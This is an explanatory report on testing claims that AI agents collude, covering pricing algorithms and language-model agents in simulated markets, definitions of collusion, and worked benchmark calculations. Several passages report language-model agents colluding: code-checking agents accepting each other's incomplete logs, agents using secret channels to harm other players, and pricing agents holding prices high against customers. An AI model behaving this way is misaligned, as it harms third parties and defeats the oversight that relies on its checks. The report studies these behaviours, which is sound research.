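# How to Test a Claim That AI Agents Are Colluding

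## Agents, repeated games and the example market

In economics, collusion is conduct by which competitors raise their joint profit at their customers' expense. It does not require an agreement, and *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) uses the word "tacit" for coordination between sellers without one. As firms have let software set their prices, economists and competition authorities have asked whether programs can collude tacitly. More recently, researchers have asked the same about language-model agents that do other work, such as checking each other's code. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers let two or more programs interact in a simulated market or task and record what happens.

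High prices are weak evidence that two pricing programs are colluding, though claims of collusion in this field typically rest on them. In 2011, two Amazon sellers offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on genetics. According to the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen (2011), one seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the second seller's, and the second seller's program set its price at 127% of the first's. Each cycle multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so about fifty cycles are enough to take a book from $135 to $23.7 million, where the price peaked on April 18. The biologist Michael Eisen recorded that the first seller's price fell to $106.23 the next day and that the second seller's soon followed, to $134.97. The prices were absurdly high and the programs did react to each other, but neither rule took profit into account, and it is hard to see who gained.

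The claim about high prices could mean several things. The prices may be higher than competition would produce, whatever the reason. Each program may be set to respond to a price cut by cutting its own price, so that neither can gain by cutting. The programs may have learned badly and failed to find a price cut that would raise profit. Two copies of one language model might both tend to charge a high price against any rival. Or the owners may have agreed on the price and entered it themselves.

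A program that punishes undercutting and one that always prices high can look identical on a chart of past prices. A tester can distinguish them by forcing a competing program to undercut for a round. The program that punishes undercutting will lower its own price, while the one that always prices high will not change its price. Working out what each explanation predicts, including the size of any price change, takes a little game theory and a market with known numbers.

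### A market with two sellers

In this report, an agent is a program that chooses actions based on what it observes. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed. Its payoff is the score the action earns, which in a market is profit. A game is any situation in which one agent's payoff also depends on what the others do. In a one-shot game, each agent acts once. In a repeated game, the same agents play the same one-shot game round after round and can react to what happened earlier.

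The running example is a market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) used in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Later researchers have reused it so often that *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) refers to it as the standard benchmark environment. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products and set their prices at the same moment in every round. Customers buy from seller 1, buy from seller 2, or go without. The share who buy from seller i follows a logit formula, a standard way of turning the attractiveness of several options into shares that add up to one:

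qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the seller's price, a = 2 is the quality of each product and a₀ = 0 is the appeal of buying nothing. The parameter μ = 0.25 governs how different the two products are in customers' eyes: the smaller it is, the more customers switch over a small difference in price. Each unit costs the seller 1, so profit per round is

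πᵢ = (pᵢ − 1) × qᵢ

Two prices serve as landmarks. The first comes from the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the one-shot version of this market the equilibrium price is about 1.473, and this is the competitive benchmark. The joint-profit maximum is the price that a single owner of both sellers would set, about 1.925. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, give both values, and anyone with a calculator can work out the profits:

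- At 1.473 each, exp((2 − 1.473)/0.25) is about 8.23. Each seller's share is 8.23/(8.23 + 8.23 + 1), or 0.471, and its profit is 0.473 × 0.471 ≈ 0.223.
- At 1.925 each, the exponential is about 1.35. Each share is 1.35/(1.35 + 1.35 + 1), or 0.365, and profit is 0.925 × 0.365 ≈ 0.337.

So each seller earns about 50% more at the higher price. Customers who buy pay 0.45 more, and the share who buy nothing rises from about 6% to 27%. The collusion index summarizes such outcomes on a scale where 0 is the competitive benchmark and 1 is the joint-profit maximum. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compute it from prices, while Calvano and colleagues apply the same scale to profits.

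The competitive and joint-profit prices depend on the market and have to be recomputed whenever it changes. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) runs the same market with four sellers, which lowers the competitive price to about 1.33 and raises the joint-profit price to about 2.05. A price of 1.45 is slightly below the competitive price with two sellers but clearly above it with four.

What keeps two independent sellers from simply charging 1.925? If each could choose only between the two landmark prices, the profits per round would be these (seller 1's first):

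| | Seller 2 charges 1.925 | Seller 2 charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1.925 | 0.337, 0.337 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.473 | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

Each seller earns more at the lower price, whatever the other charges. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because by following their own interest both sellers earn 0.223 when both could have earned 0.337. If a seller can choose any price and its rival charges 1.925, its most profitable price is about 1.66. It then earns about 0.412 and the rival earns about 0.201.

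### Why repetition can sustain a high price

In a repeated game, undercutting today can affect a seller's profits in later rounds. How much those profits matter to the seller depends on the discount factor δ, the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. With δ = 0.95, the value that Calvano and colleagues use in their baseline, a steady profit of 0.337 per round is worth 0.337/(1 − 0.95), or about 6.7.

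Suppose both sellers follow a trigger strategy, in which each charges 1.925 as long as the other does and switches permanently to 1.473 after any departure. A seller that undercuts gains about 0.07 in one round and then loses about 0.11 in every later round. Its total is about 4.6, less than it would earn by staying at the high price. Undercutting is more profitable only for very impatient sellers, with δ below about 0.39, which agrees with the threshold of "about 40 percent" that Calvano and colleagues report. In milder versions, sellers punish a departure for a few rounds and then return to the high price. All these strategies require memory, because a program that cannot observe past prices cannot react to a departure.

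This argument shows only that a high price can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Charging 1.473 in every round is also an equilibrium, as are many price paths in between, and the theory doesn't determine which one a given pair of programs will reach, or whether they will reach any. The argument also depends on the sellers not knowing which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to refrain from undercutting in that round. The threat of punishment then can't deter undercutting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This is presumably why experimenters don't tell the agents when the game will end. Lee's instructions to the agents mention only "an unknown number of rounds".

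### Two kinds of agent

Most of the experimental work uses one of two kinds of program, and they differ in ways that decide which tests are possible.

The older kind is the tabular Q-learning agent. It keeps a table with a row for every situation it can be in and a column for every action. In the example market, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 permitted prices that makes 225 rows, 15 columns and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the agent corrects the one cell it has just used:

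new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next row)

The learning rate α sets how far one round moves the estimate. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the round brings a profit of 0.30, and the highest entry in the row for the new situation is 5.20. The new estimate from that round is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24. With α = 0.15, the cell moves 15% of the way from 5.00 to 5.24, to 5.036.

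The agent usually charges the price with the highest entry in its current row. Sometimes it picks a price at random so that it can learn about the alternatives, and the rate of random picks falls toward zero as training goes on. Each round corrects only one cell, so learning is slow, and Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds for their agents to settle. The rival is also learning, so the best reply to it keeps changing, and no general theorem guarantees that the two agents will arrive at good replies to each other. Estimates stay poor in cells that the agent seldom visits. A program can therefore hold a high price simply because it never tested a profitable price cut enough to estimate its value accurately, which is the "learned badly" reading of the opening claim.

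A Q-learning agent is easy to inspect because, once training stops, its policy is a list of 225 prices that a tester can read in full. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. Results on these agents therefore show what simple learners can do, but not how often real pricing software colludes.

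The newer kind of agent runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The agent's behavior in each round depends on the model and on the prompt, the text that the experimenter's software gives it. Lee's pricing agents use a simple prompt made up of two messages. The first is the same every round and makes the model the pricing manager of a firm, with instructions to maximize cumulative profit over the long run. It includes the number of firms, the unit cost and the permitted prices, but not the demand formula or any mention of undercutting or coordination. The second message is new each round and contains a table of the last 20 rounds, along with a "plan" and an "insight" of at most 40 words each that the model wrote in the previous round. The model returns a price, a new plan and a new insight.

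Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), whose design Lee adapts, note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that each call to the model is a separate computation with no lasting memory. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training, stay the same throughout the game, so anything the agent learns in one round can carry over to the next only in the text of its prompt.

An experimenter can read a language-model agent's memory, save it, delete half of it or paste it into another run. But nobody can list the model's policy the way one can list a Q-table, because its "situations" are all the texts it might receive, and the same text can produce a different price on a second call. A Q-learning agent begins with no knowledge of markets, so its high prices must come from its learning rule, starting values and history of play. A language model, however, has been trained on a great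 deal of writing about business before round one. The runs that Fish and colleagues report last only 300 rounds, and any inclination the agents show toward high prices may have been there from the start.

Language-model agents can also collude in settings without prices. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) uses a task in which two agents each check a piece of code and then accept or reject the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only on the basis of the other's complete log. The logs are 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, but the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200 characters, so rejecting is the only verdict that follows the rules. Agents are rewarded for verdicts that turn out to be correct, which usually favors accepting. When both accept anyway, they gain and whoever relies on their checks loses.

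### What a testable claim has to name

To test "these agents are colluding", one has to turn it into an operational claim, a claim that says what to measure and what to expect. Such a claim names four things:

- A quantity that someone can compute from prices, messages or logs.
- A comparison, meaning the value that the quantity would take if the alleged collusion were absent.
- An intervention that produces the evidence or, where nobody can run the agents again, the records that will have to do instead.
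- A result that would count against the claim, written down before anyone looks.

"They collude because their prices are high" gives a rough quantity to measure, but no intervention, comparison or result that would refute it. A testable version is that two sellers have settled at 1.925 and the threat of retaliation keeps them there. To test this, the experimenter copies the run and, in one copy only, overrides seller 1's price with 1.66 for one round. The experimenter then compares seller 2's price over the next ten rounds with its price in the undisturbed copy. If the claim is right, seller 2's price falls far enough to cost seller 1 more than the 0.07 it gained from the cut. If seller 2 stays at 1.925, or if seller 1 comes out ahead, the claim is wrong for this pair and this cut. Customers would still be paying high prices, but something other than the threat of retaliation would have to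 explain them.

The same approach applies to the code-checking agents. The quantity to measure is the share of episodes in which both agents accept without a complete log. A natural comparison is a pair of fresh agents on the same tasks, and the intervention is to wipe the first pair's memory. The claim that the first pair has built up an understanding over time is doubtful if the fresh pair's share is just as high, or if the wipe doesn't change the first pair's share.

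Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require even stronger evidence for claims about mechanism. In their view, a claim that agents have learned to punish should hold up against a null model, which is a simulation of the system built without the alleged coordination. It should also hold up when each agent meets a partner it did not train with, and when the experimenter calculates the most each agent could earn by deviating. A pair of sellers that deters a one-round cut to 1.66 may still fail to deter a different deviation.

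## Definitions of collusion and what would refute each

Economists, computer scientists and courts define collusion differently, so an experiment can refute a claim of collusion under one definition but not under another. One definition is based on the prices that result, and another on the strategies that produce those prices. A third requires harm to someone outside the group, and competition law requires an agreement.

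### High prices

Under the simplest definition, agents collude if their prices or payoffs stay above the competitive benchmark. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner adopt a version from Abada and colleagues, who count as algorithmic collusion any lasting outcome above that benchmark that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Bichler and colleagues also quote the main argument for judging by outcomes, which is that high prices, not the policies behind them, harm consumers. In the example market, customers pay the extra 0.45 whether the seller feared retaliation or had never properly tried a lower price.

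Such a claim fails if prices are at the competitive benchmark, or return to it once the agents have finished learning. A price above cost isn't enough to establish the claim, because sellers of slightly different products have some market power even when they compete. That is why the competitive price in the example is 1.473 although each unit costs 1.

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, objects that high prices are a result of collusion, not collusion itself. Government regulation can keep prices up, and any firm can charge a high price without help from its rivals. Abada and colleagues' wording excludes the regulated market, but it still covers programs that charge too much because they learned badly. A regulator facing such programs might only need to require more exploration, since Bichler and colleagues cite experiments in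 which Q-learning agents that explored enough showed no collusion. The regulator can't tell whether that would work just from knowing that the price is 1.925.

### Rewards and punishments

By Harrington's own definition, firms collude when they use strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. He reasons that a firm profits from a high price only if its rivals charge one too, so it needs a way to induce them to. Collusion is then a causal link between what one firm charges today and what the others charge tomorrow. This link doesn't require intention or understanding, so the definition applies to a Q-table as well as to a sales manager.

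The punishment also has to be large enough. In Harrington's example, two firms earn 3 each per round at the high price and 2 each at the low price. A firm that undercuts earns 4 and leaves its rival with 1. Suppose both firms answer any cut with T rounds of low prices and then return to the high price. Undercutting gains 4 − 3 = 1 once and loses 3 − 2 = 1 in each round of punishment. Ignoring discounting, the threat deters if

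T × (3 − 2) > 4 − 3

so one round of punishment only breaks even and two are enough. In the example market, one round of punishment costs more than the most profitable cut gains, so a single round would do.

A claim of this kind fails the forced price cut test described earlier if the rival doesn't react, or reacts so mildly that the cut is still profitable. That refutes the claim only for the cut the tester tried. Ruling out punishment altogether requires knowing the rival's whole policy.

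That is possible with simple agents. Harrington describes an early version of Calvano and colleagues' experiment, from 2018, in which Q-learning agents could choose only a high or a low price, so a policy had to cover just four situations. In 1,000 simulations, the agents priced low in every situation 18.3% of the time, used permanent punishment 9.2% of the time, and used one-round punishment 43% of the time. The remaining simulations, about 30%, fit none of these descriptions, so a claim of collusion in Harrington's sense would need separate evidence for them, even if prices were high.

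### Genuine and spurious collusion

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues called the two sides of this difference "genuine" and "spurious" collusion. Genuine collusion relies on rewards and punishments. Prices are just as high in spurious collusion, but no threat supports them, and an agent could earn more by cutting its price but has not discovered this.

Bichler and colleagues' experiments include a clear candidate for spurious collusion. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm keeps a running average of the profit it has earned at each price, adds a bonus for prices it has seldom tried, and charges the price with the highest total. It keeps no record of what the rival charged. Bichler and colleagues accept an earlier argument that reward-punishment schemes can be ruled out in such settings. Yet prices stayed high when all the sellers ran the same version of UCB, although this effect was much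 weaker with more than three sellers. When sellers ran different algorithms, prices fell quickly to the competitive level.

Bichler and colleagues cite work by Hansen and colleagues that traces the high prices to correlated exploration. Harrington's profits illustrate how this could happen. UCB makes no random choices, so two identical copies that receive identical profits will set the same price in every round. Each copy records a profit of 3 when it prices high and 2 when it prices low, but never the 4 it could earn by undercutting the other. The high price is therefore the more profitable one in its records.

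Other experiments point toward genuine collusion. Harrington describes simulations by Hanaki and colleagues in which programs chose among 26 simple pricing rules and came to favor the ones that had earned more. One of the rules was to always price high, but the four that survived all responded to a low price with a low price. Den Boer and colleagues (2022) are more skeptical about Q-learning. Bichler and colleagues report that Den Boer's group examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason to expect it to collude easily.

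*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) sets a stricter standard than Harrington's, requiring both a complete plan of punishment and a victim. The plan is a simple penal code, which is a set of paths of play. The agents normally follow path Q⁰. If agent j departs from it, everyone switches to a path Qʲ that punishes j. The agents collude if they follow such a code and W(Q⁰) < W(Qᴺᵃˢʰ), where W is the welfare of a third party such as the customers and Qᴺᵃˢʰ is competitive play. Evidence that customers are no worse off than under competition, or that there is no punishment path, would refute the claim. The paper uses this definition in a remedy that stops Q-learning from settling on such policies. The remedy would not obviously work on two UCB programs, which have no punishment path to remove.

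### Harm to a third party

Much of what language-model agents do involves no prices, so computer scientists have looked for a definition that works in any game. *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion for partially observable stochastic games. In these games, the agents' actions change the state of the world from round to round, and each agent sees only part of that state, as in a card game with hidden hands.

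Let π be a joint policy, meaning one policy for each agent, and let rₜᵏ be agent k's payoff in round t. The agent's expected total, with later payoffs discounted by δ, is

Uᵏ(π) = E[r₀ᵏ + δr₁ᵏ + δ²r₂ᵏ + …]

Take a baseline joint policy π and another joint policy π′. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for colluders C against victims V, if all of these hold:

- C and V have no member in common, C has at least two members and V has at least one.
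- Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every colluder j in C.
- Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every victim i in V.

In words, when the agents switch from the baseline to the new policies, every colluder gains and every victim loses. Strong collusion also requires both π and π′ to be Nash equilibria.

One colluder who doesn't gain, or one victim who doesn't lose, refutes the claim for that choice of C and V. The tester has to name both groups and the baseline before looking at the scores, because almost any change in a game with many players will leave two of them better off and one worse off. A tester who picks the groups afterwards can nearly always find "collusion". Even with the groups fixed, the weak version includes some ordinary competition. For example, two sellers satisfy every condition if each learns to price more cleverly, without regard for the other, and both win customers from a third.

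*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) notes that collusion is commonly taken to have three components: secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at others' expense. The formal definition keeps only the last. The paper raises two objections to applying this definition to language models: it is unclear whether they have a coherent and consistent notion of utility, and agents may switch between victim and colluder during a game. The first objection is much weaker if U is the score that the game awards, since a score can rise whether or not the model has any preference for it. Shifting roles are a harder problem, because two agents could take turns exploiting each other and a third, and any fixed division into C and V would miss this.

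### Checking the conditions in two games

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) applies the weak version to two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, each player holds five cards and plays one to three of them face down, claiming they all match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers. In Cleanup, players collect apples next to a river. Pollution slows the growth of new apples and eventually stops it, so someone has to spend time cleaning. A player can also "zap" a neighbor, freezing it for five steps.

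Partway through a series of games, Zeng and Rudzicz offered one agent a secret tool to share with a partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a stream of strategic hints, and it became active only if the partner also accepted. The baseline π is play in a series where no agent received an offer, and π′ is play with an active tool. They tested only for weak collusion, because language-model agents need not play Nash equilibria and checking for one would require a separate analysis.

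In Liar's Bar, the colluders are Mike and Luke, and the victims are Lily and Quinn. With the private channel, the colluders' mean score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game. The victims' mean was 3.06, compared with 3.89 over the same stretch of the baseline. Both inequalities therefore hold on average, although the victims' loss is small next to the colluders' gain. The agents' behavior also suggests how the collusion worked. The colluders' rate of challenging fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and 73.7% of the secret messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner.

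The result for Cleanup is weaker:

| Secret tool | Colluders' mean score, before → after | Victims' mean score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Strategic hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The victims lost nearly everything, which clearly meets the condition on victims. But neither change in the colluders' scores is statistically significant, and with the private channel their scores fell. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the colluders gained because their cumulative score pulled ahead of the baseline's. The definition does call for a comparison with the baseline rather than with the same agents' earlier games. In Liar's Bar, however, they estimated payoffs by the mean score per game, and by that measure Cleanup shows severe harm to the victims without a clear benefit to the colluders. Under this definition, two agents that harm everyone else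 but gain nothing are not colluding. The definition also requires each colluder to gain, and an average over the pair can hide a loss by one of them.

These agents also come close to the legal idea of an agreement, since each accepted the tool and many then exchanged promises. Whether they collude in Harrington's sense is an open question. To answer it, someone would have to make Mike challenge Luke and see whether Luke starts challenging Mike.

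### Agreement

Competition law is concerned with what the firms understood. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and courts now ask whether the firms agreed to restrict competition. In the rulings that Harrington collects, judges describe such an agreement as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". European courts have used similar terms, such as a "concurrence of wills".

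An agreement in this sense is narrower than collusion as Harrington defines it. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, Judge Richard Posner wrote that a firm doesn't break antitrust law by raising its price in the expectation that competitors will follow, even if it fears the consequences if they don't, as long as it hasn't communicated with them about it. Firms can therefore keep prices high through the threat of retaliation without breaking the law.

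To win, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. A believable independent explanation defeats the claim, and price data are nearly always consistent with one. In Harrington's example, gasoline stations all raise their prices by the same amount in the same week. They may be colluding, or the wholesale price may have gone up for all of them. An economist can try to control for costs and demand but will seldom remove all doubt. If courts convicted on such evidence, they would punish some firms that were competing. Other firms would change their behavior to look innocent, for instance by delaying a price cut because a rival had just made one. Convicting innocent firms along with guilty ones would also do less to deter collusion.

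Courts look for communication because it is much harder to explain away. A competing firm usually has good reason to hide its prices from its rivals. In September 1974, the head of a real-estate firm in Montgomery County gave a dinner for nine leading realtors and announced that he would raise his commission from six to seven percent. Many of the guests did the same in the following months, and the courts found a violation. The message can be very short. In the late 1980s, airlines punishing a rival for undercutting them sometimes marked their low fares in the reservation system with "FU".

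Harrington points out that communication is only evidence of collusion. Two firms can promise each other to raise prices, but if only one does, there was no meeting of minds. Firms can also reach an understanding without communicating, by watching each other's prices.

On this basis, Harrington argues that under US law as it stood in 2018, firms whose programs learn to collude do not violate section 1, provided that the managers chose the programs independently and did not foresee the result. The programs communicate only through their prices, and he doubts that a court would accept that they had a mutual understanding. He proposes banning certain pricing algorithms outright and detecting them by reading the code or by feeding the program data and recording its prices. Courts relied on evidence of communication because they could not observe a manager's strategy, but a program can be copied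 and tested. The definition by strategy could therefore serve as a legal test in principle, though Harrington calls the practicality of the approach an open question.

### Cooperation and collusion

None of the definitions treats coordination as bad in itself. When the players in Cleanup share the work of cleaning the river, everyone gets more apples. When two of them split the cleaning and collecting between themselves and freeze the other two, they may be coordinating in much the same way, but they harm the players they freeze. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists human offenses such as price fixing and bid rigging, which also have victims outside the group. Game theorists call the choice that benefits both players of a prisoner's dilemma "cooperation". In a pricing game that choice is the high price, and the payoff table omits the customers who pay it.

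When agents work on a task together, collusion often harms whoever set the task. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts an agent as colluding when interacting with other agents causes it to depart from its assigned role. Under this definition, the agents in Cahyono's experiment that accept each other's incomplete logs would be colluding if their interaction led them to do so. The comparison with a fresh pair described earlier would help show whether it did. In *Colosseum* (2026), Nakamura and colleagues study coalitions inside groups that are supposed to cooperate. In one classroom scenario, agents use a secret channel to pursue an aim of their own, and a measure called coalition advantage tracks how well they succeed.

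Whether agents are colluding can depend on whether we judge them by their assigned task or by their effect on outsiders. Two pricing agents told to maximize long-run profit are doing their job when they keep prices at 1.925, but they harm customers. If two agents jointly refuse an order to deceive customers, customers benefit even though the agents have abandoned their assigned role. In this report, "collusion" means joint behavior that benefits the agents involved while harming a third party or undermining the task they were given. Anyone who claims collusion must specify which of these two they mean.

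### High prices without retaliation

Suppose two sellers in the example market have settled at 1.925. Their owners bought the same UCB program independently and have never spoken. A tester forces seller 1 down to 1.66, and seller 2 stays at 1.925 however long the cut lasts. To judge the harm to customers, the tester can use the standard measure for logit demand, which is μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. This is 0.25 × ln 17.46 ≈ 0.715 per potential customer at the competitive price and 0.25 × ln 3.70 ≈ 0.327 at 1.925.

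| Definition | Are the sellers colluding? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| High prices | Yes | Prices stay at 1.925, and the competitive benchmark is 1.473 |
| Rewards and punishments | No | Seller 2 doesn't react, and the cut raises seller 1's profit |
| Third-party harm, weak | Yes, if customers count as players | Each seller's profit is 0.337 instead of 0.223, and customers' benefit is less than half as large |
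| Third-party harm, strong | No | Seller 1 could earn 0.412 by charging 1.66, so the joint policy is not a Nash equilibrium |
| Agreement | No | The owners acted independently and never communicated |

Whether a tester finds weak third-party harm depends on whether they model the customers as players. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition counts only players of the game as possible victims, and the customers in this market are represented only by a formula. If the tester doesn't add them as players, there is no victim, and the claim fails regardless of the prices.

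The same prices can arise with or without an agreement between the sellers. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, UCB kept prices high only when every seller ran the same version. Owners who knew this could agree to install it and then leave the programs alone. The US Department of Justice wrote in 2017 that firms which independently adopt the same pricing algorithm are unlikely to be liable "absent concerted action". Arranging to install it together would be concerted action, so the owners would have an agreement even though their programs punished nobody.

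## Measuring outcomes against competitive and cooperative benchmarks

Anyone who claims that prices are too high or that outsiders have lost needs to measure by how much. In markets, this usually means comparing the outcome with the competitive benchmark and the joint-profit maximum. When agents share a task, it means comparing their result with the best one they could have reached together.

### Price and profit

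Let p̄ and π̄ be the average price and profit per seller over the final rounds of a run. Let N mark the competitive benchmark and M the joint-profit maximum. The collusion index by price is

(p̄ − pᴺ) / (pᴹ − pᴺ)

and the profit gain, which is the same index computed from profits, is

(π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Suppose both sellers in the example market settle at 1.775. Each then has a share of about 0.416 and a profit of 0.775 × 0.416 ≈ 0.322, so the two measures are

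- by price, (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.67
- by profit, (0.322 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) ≈ 0.87

These sellers are two thirds of the way to monopoly by price and nearly nine tenths of the way by profit. The figures differ because profit is nearly flat close to its maximum. Raising the price from 1.775 to 1.925 adds only about 0.015 to each seller's profit. By the logit measure of customer benefit used earlier, customers have lost about 70% of what they would lose at 1.925, which is closer to the price figure. The price index is therefore a better guide to what customers lost than the profit gain, which better measures what the sellers won.

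The order can also reverse. If one seller charges 1.925 and the other 1.625, the average price is still 1.775 and the price index is still 0.67, but the profit gain falls to about 0.64. The higher-priced seller earns about 0.183 and the cheaper one about 0.410. The market average doesn't show that the higher-priced seller, one of the supposed colluders, earns less than it would under competition.

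As prices rise above the joint-profit maximum, the price index keeps rising but the profit gain falls. In some of Lee's four-seller markets, every seller's price stuck at 3.00. The price index there is about 2.3, but the profit gain is about −0.4 because so many customers stop buying. Someone who saw only the negative profit gain could mistake this for fierce competition, even though customers are paying more than a perfect cartel would charge. Lee therefore reports both measures and also sorts runs into categories, including one for markets priced far above the joint-profit maximum and another for markets priced below cost.

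### How a benchmark can be wrong

Both formulas take the benchmarks as given. In the example market, the two prices satisfy

pᴺ = c + μ / (1 − q)  and  pᴹ = c + μ / (1 − 2q)

where c is the unit cost and q is each seller's share at the price in question. The formulas differ because a single owner of both sellers doesn't mind losing a customer from one to the other. In a simulation the tester knows c and μ, but in a real market someone has to estimate them. If each unit actually cost 1.35 instead of 1, the competitive price would be about 1.78. It would also be about 1.78 if the cost were 1 but μ were 0.48, meaning that customers saw the products as more different than the tester assumed. Either mistake is enough to give two ordinary competitors at 1.775 a price index of 0.67.

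A grid of permitted prices can cause a similar error. Suppose two sellers may charge only 1.40, 1.60, 1.80 or 2.00, so 1.473 is unavailable. When both charge 1.60, each earns 0.272. A seller that switches alone to 1.40 earns 0.260, and one that switches alone to 1.80 earns 0.218, so neither has a reason to change its price. Both charging 1.60 is therefore a competitive equilibrium of this game, but it scores 0.28 by price and 0.43 by profit against the usual benchmarks.

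This grid has another equilibrium at 1.40, where each seller earns 0.191 and would earn only 0.175 by moving alone to 1.60. The competitive price is therefore ambiguous, and a tester who measures from the lowest equilibrium will wrongly find collusion in a market that has reached a higher one. It is safer to compute all the one-shot equilibria on the actual grid and measure from the highest.

It also matters when prices are measured, because a learning program may charge high prices only while it is still learning. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, ran every pairing of seven standard learning algorithms for ten million rounds. The products were identical and the cheaper seller took every customer, so the competitive price was close to cost. Some algorithms used the rival's price to work out what each price they could have charged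 instead would have earned, and pairs of these reached competitive prices within 10,000 rounds. Pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and some needed millions. An experimenter who stopped after 50,000 rounds would have recorded high prices in many markets that later became competitive.

Longer runs don't always bring prices down. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that gives a bonus to prices it has seldom tried, were still setting prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling at the end. By then, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had reached the competitive region.

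A tester can at least check whether prices have stopped moving. Lee counts a run as settled if prices change by more than 0.005 in at most five of its last 50 rounds. A 300-round pilot gave almost the same results for rounds 151 to 200 as for rounds 251 to 300, which supports stopping at 200. If a market never settles, the index describes only the rounds the experimenter measured.

### How language-model agents score

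This work starts with the pricing duopoly of Fish and colleagues, whose main data date from December 2023 and January 2024. They first checked whether each candidate model could set a sensible price with no rival in the market. GPT-4 found the profit-maximizing price in all three of its trial runs, while the other four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, found it in none. This check matters because a model that can't price well alone may overcharge in a duopoly out of incompetence.

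Fish and colleagues then let two GPT-4 agents play the example market for 300 rounds and averaged the last 50. They ran 21 markets with each of two prompts, P1 and P2. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. They added in P1 that the agent should not take actions that undermine profitability, and in P2 that pricing below the competitor usually sells more of the product.

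Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts, but P1 led to much higher prices, sometimes above 1.925, and to profits close to the joint maximum. With P2, the average price was 1.689. Profit averaged 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 at the joint maximum. This gives an index of 0.48 by price and 0.55 by profit. Fresh agents given either prompt answered "yes" in 20 out of 20 trials when asked whether undercutting usually sells more, so the difference between the prompts was not due to information. In a later variant of P2, Fish and colleagues told the agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory, less patient sellers should collude less, but the average price barely changed, at 1.685.

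GPT-4 is now several generations old, and in February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2, so the index is about 0.70 by price but only 0.43 by profit. Two sellers who both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so the averages must combine quite different prices, either between the two sellers or from run to run. GPT-5.2 agents price above the competitive level, but the averages don't describe a typical market in which both sellers hold the same high price.

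The newest scores by model come from Lee, who tested the cheapest model from each of four providers at the minimum reasoning setting. Each row of the table covers 20 markets in which all four sellers ran the same model.

| Model | Mean profit gain | Median profit gain | Price index | Outcomes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 17 near monopoly profit, 3 partly collusive |
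| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.72 | 0.87 | 1.33 | 16 near monopoly profit, 4 far above the monopoly price |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 5 near monopoly profit, 5 partly collusive, 10 near competition |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.15 | −0.34 | 1.78 | 4 near monopoly profit, 14 far above the monopoly price, 2 below cost |

Half of DeepSeek's markets were close to competitive and a quarter were close to monopoly profit, although the mean suggests mild collusion. The markets run by GPT-5 nano never settled. Its plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near its rivals' prices, so prices drifted, following whichever seller had last changed its price. Customers paid more there than in any other market in the table, but it would be odd to call the sellers successful colluders, because most of them earned less than they would have under competition.

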